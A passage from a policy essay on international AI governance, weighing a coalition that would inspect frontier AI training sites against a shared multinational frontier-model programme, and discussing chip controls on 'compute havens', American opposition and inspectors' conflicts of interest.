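Developers that want secrecy have the most reason to leave. Their departure would especially hurt a future treaty, because the hosts would gain practice with routine sites but no longer be able to observe the training runs that mattered most.

Belfield proposes withholding advanced chips from any country that sets itself up as a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Chips lose their value quickly, so a haven could not rely on an old stockpile for long. But the coalition could not do this alone. Belfield places the key suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. At most three of these countries would belong to the coalition, and those three mainly supply machines, materials and memory to chipmakers. They could not easily stop finished Nvidia chips from reaching a particular country.

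The remedy also does not work for the United States, the most likely destination, and no agreement among the host countries could bring American sites into a treaty.

#### A coalition without Washington could harden its opposition

If Washington saw inspections as a hostile project by its allies, it might reject the same methods in a proposed treaty. The American retreat from the global minimum tax shows that this danger is real. American proposals face resistance even without foreign involvement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

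Opposition in the United States is not uniform, however. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, though any bill would need the president's signature. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers have asked the government for tools that could support an international slowdown. A coalition that tested such tools and published its methods could give American supporters practical evidence. Opponents would find it harder to call inspections unworkable after 150 of them, especially if none had exposed American companies' secrets.

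The evidence does not settle which effect would be stronger. Hosts can reduce the risk by inviting American officials to observe inspections and by leaving limits on training out of their first agreement. If an American developer's secrets leaked, several years of successful inspections would probably not repair the damage to the prospects of a treaty.

### The Oxford alternative: building a shared frontier programme

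A blueprint for multinational AI development from the University of Oxford proposes that much the same coalition pool its resources to build frontier AI itself, instead of setting conditions for the foreign companies that build it now.

Belfield's fourth institution is similar but includes the United States. Belfield compares an allied project with private and purely national ones on seven criteria and ranks it best on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. It ranks second on security and last on feasibility. Belfield also considers a version without the United States that could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia, but calls it very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian members depend on the United States for their defence.

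The $500 billion programme that Leicht describes would need roughly a fifth of all the AI capacity that Europe, South Korea and Canada are known to be running or planning by 2030. Common hosting conditions would need only some new law and perhaps a few dozen inspectors. If it succeeded, the programme would give members a model that Washington could not simply switch off, whereas hosting conditions would leave them dependent on American developers.

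The strategies also differ in which treaties they suit. A shared programme would fit Belfield's system, in which a few closely supervised projects carry out the largest training runs. The MIRI draft would forbid such a programme, because no competitive frontier model could be trained under its limit of 10^24 operations. Members that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a programme might then oppose a strict treaty. A register and a team of inspectors would be useful under either system.

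The coalition's governments would have a conflict of interest if they inspected American companies' sites while building a competing model. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain frontier developers' technology, and this conflict would give American companies much stronger grounds to suspect it. The coalition could separate the inspectors from the model programme's staff by law and bar anyone from moving between the two groups for several years.

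The programme's own data centre would be harder to inspect independently. If every member owned a share, no member's inspectors would be independent, and the coalition would need inspectors from a country outside the programme or from an international agency that does not yet exist.
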